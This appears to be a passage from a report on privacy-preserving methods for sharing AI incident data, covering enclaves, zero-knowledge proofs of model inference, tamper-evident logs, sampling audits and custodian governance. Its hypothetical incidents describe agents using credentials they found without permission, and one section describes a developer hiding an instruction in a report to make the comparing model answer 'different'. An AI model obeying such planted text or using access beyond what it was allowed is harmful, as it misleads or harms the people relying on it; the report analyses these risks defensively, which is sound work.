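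In September 2026, Duddu and He described what they call the first working version. It runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, both in enclave mode. It can answer questions about one party's confidential document, find what several parties' private lists have in common, or look something up in a private database. For database lookups, the model reads every record in the same order, so the record that held the answer stays hidden from the server.

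Duddu and He found that an enclave alone is not enough, because a model can repeat secrets in its answers. They therefore trained the main model to resist attempts to make it copy out sensitive passages. Another model checks each answer for disguised secrets, and if it finds any, a further step rewrites the answer without them. The main model also pads every answer to a fixed length so that nobody can learn anything from how long it takes to respond.

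The researchers report negligible leakage, even against attackers who knew about the defences, and a drop of less than 6 percentage points on general tests of knowledge and common sense. These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the method in some respects. The researchers used public datasets and marked the sensitive words in advance, whereas a real incident report could contain a secret that nobody had thought to mark. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check answers for disguised secrets and to judge whether any had got through. If the model missed a disguised secret the first time, it might well miss it again, so the true leakage could be higher.

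The defences add to the enclave's small overhead because a second model has to check every answer and some answers need a rewrite. Signing a separate attestation for every party would also be slow, so the enclave signs one attestation for each batch of answers.

### Two developers compare incident reports

Suppose company C has a report about an agent that was tidying test files, found a password in an old log and used it to enter a customer database. Company E has a report about an agent that was booking travel, found a login in a support message and used it to change a supplier's records. Each company wants to know whether the other has seen the same failure, but neither wants to show its report.

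Private set intersection would find no match, because the reports share almost no words. A model could detect that both agents used credentials they had found by chance and had no permission to use. The comparison might go as follows.

1. C and E agree on a model, a definition of "the same failure" and three permitted answers: "same", "different" and "unclear".
2. They each check the enclave's attestation, which shows that it will run that model with that question and those limits.
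3. They send their reports to the enclave over encrypted connections.
4. The model compares the reports. A simple program outside the model, but inside the enclave, blocks anything except the three permitted answers.
5. Both companies receive the answer at the same moment, and the enclave erases the reports.

If the answer is "same", the companies can decide whether their engineers should talk. If it is "different", each company learns very little about the other's incident.

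Most of the protection here comes from the limit on answers. An answer with three possible values can't contain a password or a customer's name, whatever text the model generates. An explanation would be more useful, but it could leak secrets, and C and E would then depend on a checking model like the one that failed in Clio.

Repeated comparisons would leak more. E could invent reports of many different failures and submit them one by one to find out what had happened at C. With three possible answers to each, 13 questions could in principle distinguish about 1.6 million possibilities. C and E should therefore agree in advance on how many comparisons to run.

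### When the model is wrong or someone tricks it

A model's judgement that two failures are "the same" is an opinion, unlike a secure sum, which is either right or wrong and whose arithmetic anyone can repeat on test data. Suppose a model compares each of C's 7 reports with each of E's 12, and two of the 84 pairs really match. If the model recognises 90% of true matches but wrongly matches 5% of the other pairs, it will find on average 1.8 true matches and 4.1 false ones, so about 70% of its matches will be wrong. C and E would have to reveal more about each pair to find out which matches were real.

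Anthropic's pilot shows how such errors arise. Anthropic warns researchers that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, and may call an answer that agrees with the user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. It notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. A custodian that asked a model what went wrong in each incident could easily publish an alarming and false account.

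The outside researchers practised on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. This helped, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with real Claude users. A custodian could similarly practise on published incidents, and could also add invented reports with known answers to the real ones to measure how often the model was wrong.

Manipulation is harder to measure. If C had already warned other developers about this failure, E might not want anyone to know that it had ignored the warning. E could hide an instruction in its report telling the model to answer "different". The limit on answers would not help, because "different" is a permitted answer. The attestation would also be valid, since the agreed model did read the agreed reports. This could also happen by accident, since a prompt quoted in an honest report might hijack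 the model.

C and E could reduce the risk by using several unrelated models and accepting an answer only when the models agree. C and E would also have to decide whose models to use. C would probably object to a model made by E, and if E kept the weights secret, C could not examine them for hidden behaviour. An open model avoids this problem, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can study it on their own computers and refine their attacks in advance.

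## How zero-knowledge proofs verify a claim without showing the evidence

Often a custodian only needs to check what one developer says about its own data. Suppose developer E announces that fewer than four of its 12 incidents last month were severe. With a zero-knowledge proof, E can convince the custodian that this is true without handing over the incident log. Secret sharing, which can add up five developers' incident counts, doesn't help here because E already has all the data needed to check the claim.

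### Commitments

E first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of its log without revealing them, so that E cannot change them later. The simplest kind uses a hash, like the one that identifies an enclave's software.

A hash alone does not hide a small number. If E published the hash of "12", anyone could compute the hashes of 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. E therefore joins a long random number to the 12 and hashes the two together. If the random number has 128 bits, testing every possibility against a single count would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion tries per second. To open the commitment, E reveals the 12 and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash. E cannot open the commitment as 2, because that would require a random number that gives the same hash with 2, and nobody knows how to find one.

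A severity mark has only two possible values, so it is even easier to guess than a count. Each log entry needs its own random number, because opening one entry would otherwise reveal the number that hides the rest.

For a long log, E can hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one code is left. E can later open any one of 1,000 entries by revealing that entry, its random number and 10 hashes. If a newspaper reported an incident in March, the custodian could ask for the matching entry and confirm that E wrote it before the story appeared.

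### Three properties and a small example

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Such a proof has three properties.

- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the custodian accepts it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the developer has almost no chance of getting it accepted, however it cheats.
- Zero knowledge: the custodian learns only that the claim is true. More exactly, it could have produced everything it saw during the proof by itself, without the developer's secret.

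Suppose developer D wants to send a confidential report and prove that it comes from D. When D registered with the custodian, it chose a secret number, 6, and published the number 8, which is the remainder when 5 to the power 6 is divided by 23. D now has to show that it knows the secret number.

1. D picks a new random number, 9, and sends 5 to the power 9, which is 11 modulo 23.
2. The custodian flips a coin.
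3. If it lands heads, D reveals the 9, and the custodian checks that it gives 11.
4. If it lands tails, D reveals 9 + 6 = 15. The custodian checks that 5 to the power 15 equals 11 × 8. Both are 19 modulo 23.

If the sum in step 4 exceeds 21, D subtracts 22, which leaves the result unchanged. D can answer both heads and tails, so D always passes. An impostor can prepare for only one of them, because anyone who could answer both could subtract one answer from the other to get the secret (15 − 9 = 6). An impostor therefore has a 50% chance of passing one round and about one chance in a million of passing 20.

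The custodian sees either the 9 or the 15, never both, and each on its own is just a random number. The custodian could even have forged a record of a tails round by choosing 15 first and working backwards to the 11. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 6 by trial and error, so real systems use far larger ones.

### Proving that few incidents were severe

E can use the same kind of coin flip to prove its claim about severe incidents. Suppose its log marks two of the 12 as severe.

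1. E commits separately to the severity mark of each entry.
2. E adds commitments to three dummy marks, which it can set as it likes. It makes one severe and two not severe, so exactly three of the 15 marks are now severe.
3. E makes a shuffled copy of all 15 commitments, with new random numbers so that nobody can match the copies to the originals.
4. The custodian flips a coin. On heads, E shows which copy came from which original, without opening any of them. On tails, E opens all the copies, and the custodian checks that exactly three are severe.
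5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 another 19 times.

These commitments have to use powers, as in D's proof, rather than hashes. E can then show that a copy matches its original by revealing only the difference between their random numbers.

If four real entries were severe, no choice of dummies could bring the total down to three. E would have to cheat on either the shuffle or the marks, and each coin flip would have a 50% chance of exposing the cheating. An honest E always shows three severe marks and 12 others, so the custodian cannot tell whether the log contains zero, one, two or three severe incidents. The custodian still learns that the log has 12 entries, but E could hide this by padding every month's log to the same length with blanks.

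If the proof passes, the custodian knows that:

- E fixed the marks when it published the commitments and has not changed them since
- the committed log has at most three entries marked severe.

It still does not know:

- whether E left incidents out of the log
- whether E marked a serious breach as minor
- whether E means the same thing by "severe" as other developers do.

A series of proofs can reveal the exact count, as a series of yes-or-no findings can. This could happen if E proves "fewer than four" and then refuses to prove "fewer than three".

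A fixed rule would give E less freedom to choose its own marks. For example, the log could record the money lost in each incident, and E could prove that at most three losses exceeded $1 million. For free text, E could prove that it assigned each mark by running an agreed language model on the report. That proof would have to cover everything the model computed, which is far more work than shuffling 15 marks.

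### Proofs that anyone can check later

The coin flips convince only the custodian, since E and the custodian could have agreed on them beforehand. To convince the public, E can replace the coin with a hash of the messages it has sent so far. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed this method in 1986, and most practical systems use it. E can't choose the result directly, but it can keep making new copies until the hash gives the result it wants. With 20 rounds that would take about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer, so such a proof needs 100 rounds or more.

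The security argument for the Fiat-Shamir method depends on treating the hash as truly random. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail in a popular family of proof systems based on the GKR protocol. A dishonest developer can write a program that computes the hash internally and so predicts the challenges in its own proof. The researchers showed how to rewrite any program so that a proof of a wrong answer passes, even though the program still gives the right answers and testing it would not reveal the trick.

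Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev responded with a modified method that adds a specially designed computing puzzle to each proof to block attacks of this type. A custodian has simpler defences. It can write the program itself, so that the developer cannot plant anything in it, or go back to sending random challenges directly.

### From tiny models to large ones

To prove what a language model did, a developer commits to the model's weights, runs the model and proves that the answer came from those weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that this takes so much computing because AI chips are designed for rough arithmetic on small numbers, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic on larger ones. The proof also has to account for every intermediate number the model computes. A method called sumcheck makes this manageable by reducing a claim about a sum of a billion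 terms to 30 rounds of random challenges, each of which halves the size of the problem.

The first results covered only tiny models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers attach proofs to their benchmark scores. A customer who later doubted an answer could challenge the developer to prove that the model with that score had produced it. For the largest language model they tried, which had 250,000 parameters, proving a single token took 46 minutes and checking the proof took less than three seconds. They noted that a developer can answer at once and supply the proof later, which would suit a custodian that only wants to check a random sample of answers.

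*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to training. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that it got the weights by training on that data. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, such as a count of documents that mention a pathogen, and receive the answer with a proof. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect harmful examples planted in the data.

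Proving every step of training is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system takes 328 seconds per step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take 38 days. Liang and colleagues instead prove only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, which prevents the developer from training the model on it. The developer then proves the score. Because the developer reads the test text to do this, the auditor can use it only once. The proof also does not show how the developer trained the model, although the paper calls it a proof of training.

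Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which works on a model with 401 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system for open models such as Qwen2.5-32B. The table compares them with earlier work, including zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested on a model with 7 billion parameters.

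| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 1.1–1.5 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds | 18–21 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32.5 billion | A prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens in all | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
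| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion | One token after a long prompt | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

Xia and colleagues warn that figures like these come from different machines and security levels, so they support only rough comparisons. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof, but added up separate measurements for each type of operation, made on artificial data. Even so, there has been much progress since 2024. FlashProve handles a model 1.6 million times larger than South and colleagues' and takes seconds instead of most of an hour.

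The two newest systems have opposite weaknesses. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, so it provides little assurance about the rest of a reply. Solberg, who is promoting a rival system, adds that a truncated reply still passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable covers every token and the point where the reply ends, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Neither system seems ready for having an agreed model read E's secret reports, because that proof would have to hide the text instead of the weights. Such a proof looks feasible, since Allen and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs can hide a model's input fairly naturally.

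Both systems also prove the behaviour of a slightly altered model, so a proven safety score applies only to that version. Ordinary AI chips can give slightly different results depending on how they group their calculations, so the developer has to convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B's most likely next token matched the original's only 86% of the time. Conversion lowered two newer Qwen models' scores on a general-knowledge test by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

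Anthropic suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A proof could show which model produced an answer, but not that the developer had no other model in training. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers have their own reason to want these proofs, because they could reveal that an insider had tampered with a model in use.

### Proofs compared with enclaves

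An enclave's attestation can also link an answer to a particular model, and it costs far less than a proof. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply from Qwen2.5-32B as to generate it. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A test that normally costs $10 to run would cost less than $11 in an enclave with a 7% overhead, and very roughly $400 to $950 with a proof.

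Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is too expensive for every customer's chat but affordable for an occasional audit. A safety test with 1,000 such requests would cost $64 and take one graphics processor about 26 hours. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for audits on demand and cheaper methods for continuous checks.

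One faster method checks a random path through the model instead of the whole computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to all of the model's intermediate values took 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Allen and colleagues explain that this method works well against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but less well against one that fabricates the intermediate values.

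A zero-knowledge proof takes extra computation, but it removes the need to trust a chip maker or whoever houses the machine. Its security depends instead on mathematical assumptions and on software without serious bugs, so the $1,000 devices that defeated enclaves in 2025 would not help anyone forge a proof. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove FlashProve's protocol secure, but they only tested the code that runs it. Someone who forges a proof can get a false claim accepted but learns no secrets, whereas someone who breaks into an enclave can read the data.

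The main limitation of proofs is that whoever makes the proof has to see everything that goes into it. This is fine for E's own log, but it rules proofs out for double-blind evaluations, which still need an enclave.

### The nuclear warhead protocol

People who propose zero-knowledge checks on AI often cite an idea from arms control. A country that has agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads must convince inspectors that the objects it presents are real warheads, but any detailed measurement would reveal their design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

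The inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors, which count how many get through at each point. Before the test, the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead lets about 300 neutrons through at one point and 650 at another, the host loads 700 and 350. After the test, every detector reads about 1,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture and learn nothing about the design. A fake that let 400 neutrons through at the first point would produce a reading of 1,100 there. Like E's dummy marks, the starting counts bring a secret number up to a total that both sides know in advance.

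To prevent the host from choosing starting counts that suit a fake, the inspectors also test a warhead they believe to be real, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares a set of detectors for each object, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which. If one set suits only a fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of using it on the real warhead and exposing the deception. Repeated tests make cheating very unlikely to succeed. The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations, but Goldston and Glaser later helped demonstrate the method with arrangements of metal cubes.

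Part of this applies to AI. Liang and colleagues' auditor also chooses after the developer has committed, so the developer cannot prepare for the choice. A custodian could similarly confirm that a developer's public model matches the one that passed an evaluation, without learning anything about the weights.

But a match provides less assurance in AI. A match confirms that a warhead is what the treaty needs the country to dismantle, but a model that matches an evaluated one is only as safe as the evaluation was good. A developer can also delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy, which nobody can do with a warhead. The biggest difference is that neutrons measure the warhead itself, so the host can't simply make up the evidence, whereas a proof about E's incident log starts from whatever E chose to write in it.

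## Checking that the data supplied are true and complete

A zero-knowledge proof about developer E's incident log does not show that the log itself is true or complete, and the other tools have the same limit. Secret sharing adds up whatever counts the developers enter, and an enclave runs the agreed program on whatever files they upload. Differential privacy adds noise to a total whether or not the total is correct. A custodian that wants input verification, meaning assurance that the data are genuine and complete, needs a separate method.

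### How the data go wrong

Bad data can get into a custodian's totals in four ways.

- False entries: E's agent costs a customer $2 million, and E records the loss as $20,000. Outsiders can add false entries too, for example by planting chats in a usage log.
- Omitted entries: E has 12 incidents and deletes 10 of them before the custodian's program runs.
- Differing definitions: C counts near misses and A does not, so C's 7 incidents and A's 3 may come from equally safe companies.
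- The wrong model or log: D submits a well-behaved model for evaluation and sells a different one, or hands over the log of a small pilot product instead of its main one.

Beers and Toner warn that a model's owner could game an audit by deleting the model's prediction logs or swapping the audited model for another. In 2025 OpenMined said evaluators may not have enough access to detect a swap.

All four can also happen without any dishonesty. In 2020 Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to its news feed while academics were running an experiment on the feed with the company's cooperation. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a case where undisclosed changes could have affected the conclusions of a well-designed study. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if a developer happened to tighten its safety filters during the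 test.

### Facebook's missing users

From early 2020, Facebook gave outside researchers privacy-protected data that left out about half of its American users, and nobody noticed for more than a year and a half.

The data went to Social Science One, a research consortium led by professors Gary King and Nathaniel Persily. The data covered 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook. For each link, researchers could see roughly how many users had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by month, country, age and gender. For Americans, the data also included a political score, which Facebook estimated from the pages people followed.

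King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the release to take two months, but it took twenty. They thought that providing totals for each link, vetting researchers and monitoring their analyses would protect users well enough. Facebook also wanted differential privacy, and they agreed despite disagreeing with the company's reading of the law. Researchers might have preferred the original data, but these were "not on offer".

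Facebook launched its Condor URLs dataset on 17 January 2020 (Messing, 2020, *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*). On 8 September 2021, nearly 20 months later, Facebook and Social Science One told researchers that the US data mistakenly left out users who had interacted too little with political pages to get a political score. Facebook said that data from other countries were sound.

*How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (The Markup, 2021) puts the number of American users at 220 million, so about 110 million people were missing. They accounted for less than half of the activity. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) later compared the two versions of the data and found that the flawed one contained 77.3% of all shares of news links and 59.1% of all views.

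Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem in August 2021 when he noticed that the researchers' data did not match the figures in a report Facebook had just published on the most widely viewed content in its American news feed. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that Facebook blamed a "technical error" and apologised on a call with 47 people, one of whom said that every project represented there was at risk. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Washington Post article in which King said that at least 110 researchers had received the data, on which dozens of papers relied.

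The known damage turned out to be smaller than the researchers feared. When Guess and colleagues reran their analysis on corrected data, many estimates shifted slightly but the patterns held. Allen, Mobius and colleagues had estimated that 10% of American users' clicks on links in the dataset went to fake news sites in December 2018. Their *Addendum to: Research note* (2022) lowers this to 7%, because the missing users clicked on fake news much less often. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that one researcher worried that Facebook was undermining their work on purpose. The correction makes that less likely, since the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

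### How far privacy protection hid the error

Random noise largely cancels out in large totals, so it could not hide the missing users, whose absence cut views by 41%. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021), for example, puts the views of Fox News links at between 22.2 and 22.3 billion, a range of less than 1%.

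The form of the data was more to blame. Fraxanet and colleagues point out that the dataset does not give the number of unique users, overall or in any group. Researchers could see billions of views but could not tell whether they came from 110 million or 220 million people, and they had to work on Facebook's servers. Bailey and colleagues did not keep a copy of the earlier version, so they could not check what Facebook had changed since its release.

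Facebook could have published the number of users without endangering anyone's privacy, because the noise needed to hide one user in that count is tiny next to 110 million. Anyone who knew roughly how many Americans used Facebook would then have seen the problem on the first day. With little effort, a custodian could ask each developer how many users, agent sessions and products its incident count covers. If E reported 2 incidents from 10,000 sessions but told investors that it ran millions, the custodian would know that something was missing.

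Another clue, which needed no extra data, was that every American in the dataset had a political score, although many people follow no political pages. This looks odd in hindsight, but a researcher studying political differences has little reason to notice that people without a score are missing.

### Whether people catch what totals hide

People who read individual records notice things they were not looking for. In *What content is popular on Facebook?*, Zuckerman (2021) read Facebook's published list of its most viewed links and found that the top one, with 87.2 million views, was the homepage of a speaking agency for former Green Bay Packers football players. He concluded that something was "wacky" about the data. He could not have noticed this if Facebook had published only the total views of all links. Similarly, a person reading E's incident reports might notice that two describe the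 same event, or that none dates from a week when E's service was down, but neither would be visible in a secure sum.

However, people with access to detailed data can still miss mistakes. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook had for more than two years overstated the average time people spent watching videos, because it divided the total by the wrong number. Its staff had all the raw data. The Upworthy Research Archive is an open collection of 32,487 experiments on news headlines. After publishing it, its creators found evidence that faulty randomisation may have affected 7,004 of the experiments, or 22%, as Matias, Munger and colleagues report in a correction to the original paper.

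Secrecy probably does the most harm when records are few and detailed. A person can read 24 incident reports in a day and learn a lot from them. Hiding a million chats from human readers does much less harm, provided that someone checks the totals for coverage, because nobody could read them all anyway.

### Fixing the records before anyone asks

A developer can make its logs hard to alter by signing each record when its software creates it. Suppose E's software writes a numbered record of every action its agents take, includes a hash of the previous record and signs the result. Every hour, E sends the latest hash to the custodian. If E later deletes record 412, the hash in record 413 no longer matches the record before it. E could rebuild the records from 413 onwards, but the new hashes would differ from the ones the custodian already has.

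This assumes that the software records every action and that E cannot switch it off or run some agents without it. A signed record can also be false. Running the logging software in an enclave would make false records harder to produce, but would not stop E from using another machine. Signing suits events that software can record automatically. People often recognise an incident only weeks later, so E should sign its agents' actions as they happen and decide afterwards which were incidents.

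A developer could have one model audited and serve customers a different one. To address this, Bluemke and colleagues suggest a trusted public registry of audited models. Like the public log in Attestable Audits, the registry would help only if the developer served customers from enclaves or proved that its answers came from the audited model. Few developers would do either voluntarily at current prices.

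A commitment, which fixes a log's contents without revealing them, stops a developer from editing the log to suit a particular question. If E commits to its log every month and the custodian asks in November about stolen credentials, E cannot then remove the embarrassing cases. This works only if E did not expect the question when it committed. Every developer knows that the custodian will ask for the number of incidents, so a dishonest one would leave some out before committing.

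### Range checks on secret numbers

When developers add up their incident counts by secret sharing, a dishonest developer can enter an impossible number. Suppose the servers calculate modulo 101 and developer E enters 91 instead of 12. The other four counts add up to 12, so the total is 103, which leaves a remainder of 2. In effect, E has entered −10 and cancelled 10 of the other developers' 12 incidents.

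A range check prevents this without revealing E's count. E writes 12 in binary as 01100 and splits each of the five digits into secret shares. The servers multiply each digit by one less than itself and reveal only the product, which is 0 only if the digit is 0 or 1. They then calculate the count from the five digits, so it must be between 0 and 31.

The check catches only implausible lies, so E can still enter 2, which is well within the range. Narrower limits would catch more lies but would also reject an honest figure from a developer that had an unusually bad month.

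### Comparing with outside sources

Giglietto found Facebook's error by comparing two sources that both came from Facebook. Such a comparison can expose an honest mistake if separate teams prepare the two publications, but a company that set out to deceive would make them agree. A custodian therefore also needs sources that developers do not control. For AI incidents, these could include victims, insurers, whistleblowers and the companies that host AI agents.

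Comparing sources is less reliable when they measure slightly different things. In July 2021, weeks before the error came to light, *Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook's data with browsing records from a representative panel run by the company Nielsen. Fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in Facebook's data and 2.5% in Nielsen's. The researchers suspected that the difference came from Facebook's rule of including only links with at least 100 public shares, a threshold that fake news is more likely to reach. When they kept only the Nielsen links that also appeared in Facebook's data, the Nielsen figure rose to 7%.

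The researchers were right about the rule, and reasonably treated 7% as close enough to 10%. But the missing users caused the remaining gap, which closed when Facebook corrected the data. The researchers had seen a sign of the error but didn't recognise it, because it had several innocent explanations. For example, Nielsen's panel covered only desktop computers, while Facebook's data included phones.

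Agreed definitions would make such gaps easier to interpret. Even within Facebook, two tools defined a "public share" differently. One counted any post that a user had set to public, and the other counted only posts by public pages, groups and profiles. When Facebook changed what counted as a view of a link, it published the top links under both methods (Stepanov, 2022, *Widely Viewed Content Report, First Quarter 2022*). A custodian that changes its definition of an incident should likewise report incidents under both definitions, or readers may mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in safety.

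Outside sources can also disappear. Engadget reports that in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through a browser extension. Facebook called the collection unauthorised scraping. AI developers could also cut off researchers who gather their own evidence by using a model.

### Reading a random sample

A custodian can also have an inspector read a small random sample of the raw records and compare them with other evidence. Suppose a developer supplies 1,000 records and 5% of them are false. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a true record, so the chance that 60 checks all do is about 0.95^60, or 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The exact figure is slightly higher because the inspector never picks the same record twice.

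| False records among 1,000 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread falsification but can easily miss a single disguised catastrophe. It also works badly for short lists. If one of E's 12 incident reports is false, an inspector who checks three of them has only a 25% chance of finding it, and would have to check all 12 to be at least 95% sure of finding it.

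These figures assume that the inspector can recognise a false record. A report that describes a $20,000 loss may look normal until someone compares it with the customer's claim for $2 million. The inspector must also choose the sample at random, after the developer has committed to the records. Otherwise the developer could correct the chosen records or offer only its best ones.

### Looking for records that are not there

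Random checks of Facebook's dataset would probably not have exposed its error, because the clicks and views it included were genuine. Likewise, if E deletes 10 of its 12 incidents, an inspector who reads the remaining two will find both true. Omissions are harder to detect because there is no list of missing records to sample from.

The inspector has to start from a different list and check whether the incidents on it are in the log. The fullest list would be every session that E's agents ran. Suppose there were a million, including the 10 that E left out. A random sample of 60 would have a 0.06% chance of including any of the 10, and the inspector would need to check about 259,000 sessions for a 95% chance. A language model in an enclave could read that many, but it would miss some incidents and raise many false alarms.

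Shorter lists are more practical to check. Incidents tend to leave traces in a company's other records, such as security alerts, refunds, customer complaints and emergency shutdowns of agents. Deleting a line from an incident log is easier than removing every trace of the event from the billing system. An inspector could take 60 shutdowns and ask why each one did or did not count as an incident. This check assumes that the people who keep the other records are not part of the deception.

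Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose outside sources report four incidents at E, and three of them are among the 12 in its log. This suggests that the log contains about three-quarters of E's incidents, so the true number is about 16. With only four cases, the estimate is very uncertain. It is probably also too low, because a developer is more likely to record an incident that outsiders already know about.

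A custodian could test a log more directly by arranging harmless incidents. Testers posing as ordinary customers could lead E's agents into 10 prearranged breaches of dummy systems, and the custodian could then count how many E reports. E would have to agree to the tests in general without knowing when they would happen.

### Penalties for false reports

Penalties can deter false reports even when checks catch only some of them. Suppose E would gain $10 million by hiding a breach and has a 5% chance of getting caught, in which case it loses the gain and pays a fine. The fine has to exceed $190 million before hiding the breach loses money on average, because a 95% chance of gaining $10 million offsets a 5% chance of losing $190 million. If better inspections raise the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $10 million is enough.

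A voluntary scheme cannot usually impose fines like these. It can expel a member, but a developer with a lot to hide may be glad to leave. A contract could set damages in advance, though developers would have to agree to them. By contrast, ANES (2023), a survey project on American elections, states in its guide to another set of Facebook data that Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not promise that the data are free of errors or that it will correct any it finds.

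Penalties also depend on someone being able to tell a lie from a mistake. Facebook had nothing obvious to gain from leaving out half of its users, so a fine for lying would not have prevented the error. A fine for carelessness might have, but it could also lead honest developers to report less. The fairest rule is probably to punish deliberate falsehoods and late corrections heavily, but not mistakes that developers promptly correct themselves. A safe harbour for developers that report incidents should therefore not cover falsified reports.

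### How much raw access someone must keep

Facebook could correct its dataset because it still had the original records. Developers who erased their records after each secure computation could not do the same. They should therefore keep the raw data on their own systems for a fixed period, along with commitments that show the data have not changed.

Someone other than the developer also has to be able to read some of the records. Reading a few dozen random chats a month would reveal widespread falsification of usage logs, and coverage counts would reveal large gaps. Inspection requires much fuller access to incident reports from the most advanced developers, because these reports are few and a single false one matters. An inspector should be able to read every report of a severe incident and trace any outside complaint through the developer's alerts, bills and agent logs.

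A separate inspector for each developer could do this reading instead of the custodian. The inspector would work on the developer's premises, take no copies and tell the custodian only how many records were wrong and in what way. A thief who broke into the custodian would then find no reports, and a dishonest inspector could expose only one company. But if nobody outside the developers is allowed to read any raw records, the custodian cannot know whether its total of 24 is right, however securely it adds up the counts.

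## Whether a custodian that sees no raw data still has to be trusted

An inspector can read some raw records on a developer's premises while the custodian sees none. Such a custodian could not leak, sell or exploit the records, which suggests that nobody would need to trust it.

1. The custodian cannot read the data that developers supply.
2. The published results do not give those data away.
3. The data are true and complete.
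4. The agreed computation is the one that ran.
5. Nobody can change the rules alone.
6. Therefore nobody has to trust the custodian.

Trusting the custodian still means relying on it when you could neither prevent nor detect its misconduct.

The first premise can hold if the organisations running the servers do not collude or if nobody tampers with the enclave. The second holds well for users in large datasets but poorly for one developer among five. The third depends on inspection and outside sources, because cryptography cannot guarantee that a developer's log is truthful. The fourth is the easiest to secure, although attestations depend on the chip maker and proofs about large language models still require a lot of computation.

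### Who can change the rules

The fifth premise concerns flow governance, and the other four depend on it. Suppose five developers send their incident reports to an enclave that may only count them, and the custodian then replaces the counting program with one that lists customers' names. The enclave would run the new program correctly on genuine data. The safeguards therefore depend on who can approve questions and code, hold the keys, set ε, update the software and switch the system off.

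With two parties, approval is simple because both have to agree. In the 2024 trial with GPT-2, Trask and colleagues had both organisations sign all the code before it ran, and gave them a shared log where they could check every action. A scheme with more than two parties needs a voting rule.

Suppose the five developers, the custodian and a consumer group each hold one key, and any change needs a fixed number of the seven keys. If that number is five or fewer, the developers acting together can make a change without the other two parties. If it is three or more, they can block a change, because the other two parties hold only two keys. No fixed number prevents both, because it would have to be at least six and at most two.

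A better rule would treat the groups separately. For example, a change might need approval from the custodian, the consumer group and any three of the five developers. No party could then change the rules alone, and no single developer could block a change, though three together could. Trask and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for smart electricity meter data, with control shared among outside groups that are unlikely to collude against customers, such as environmental or privacy organisations.

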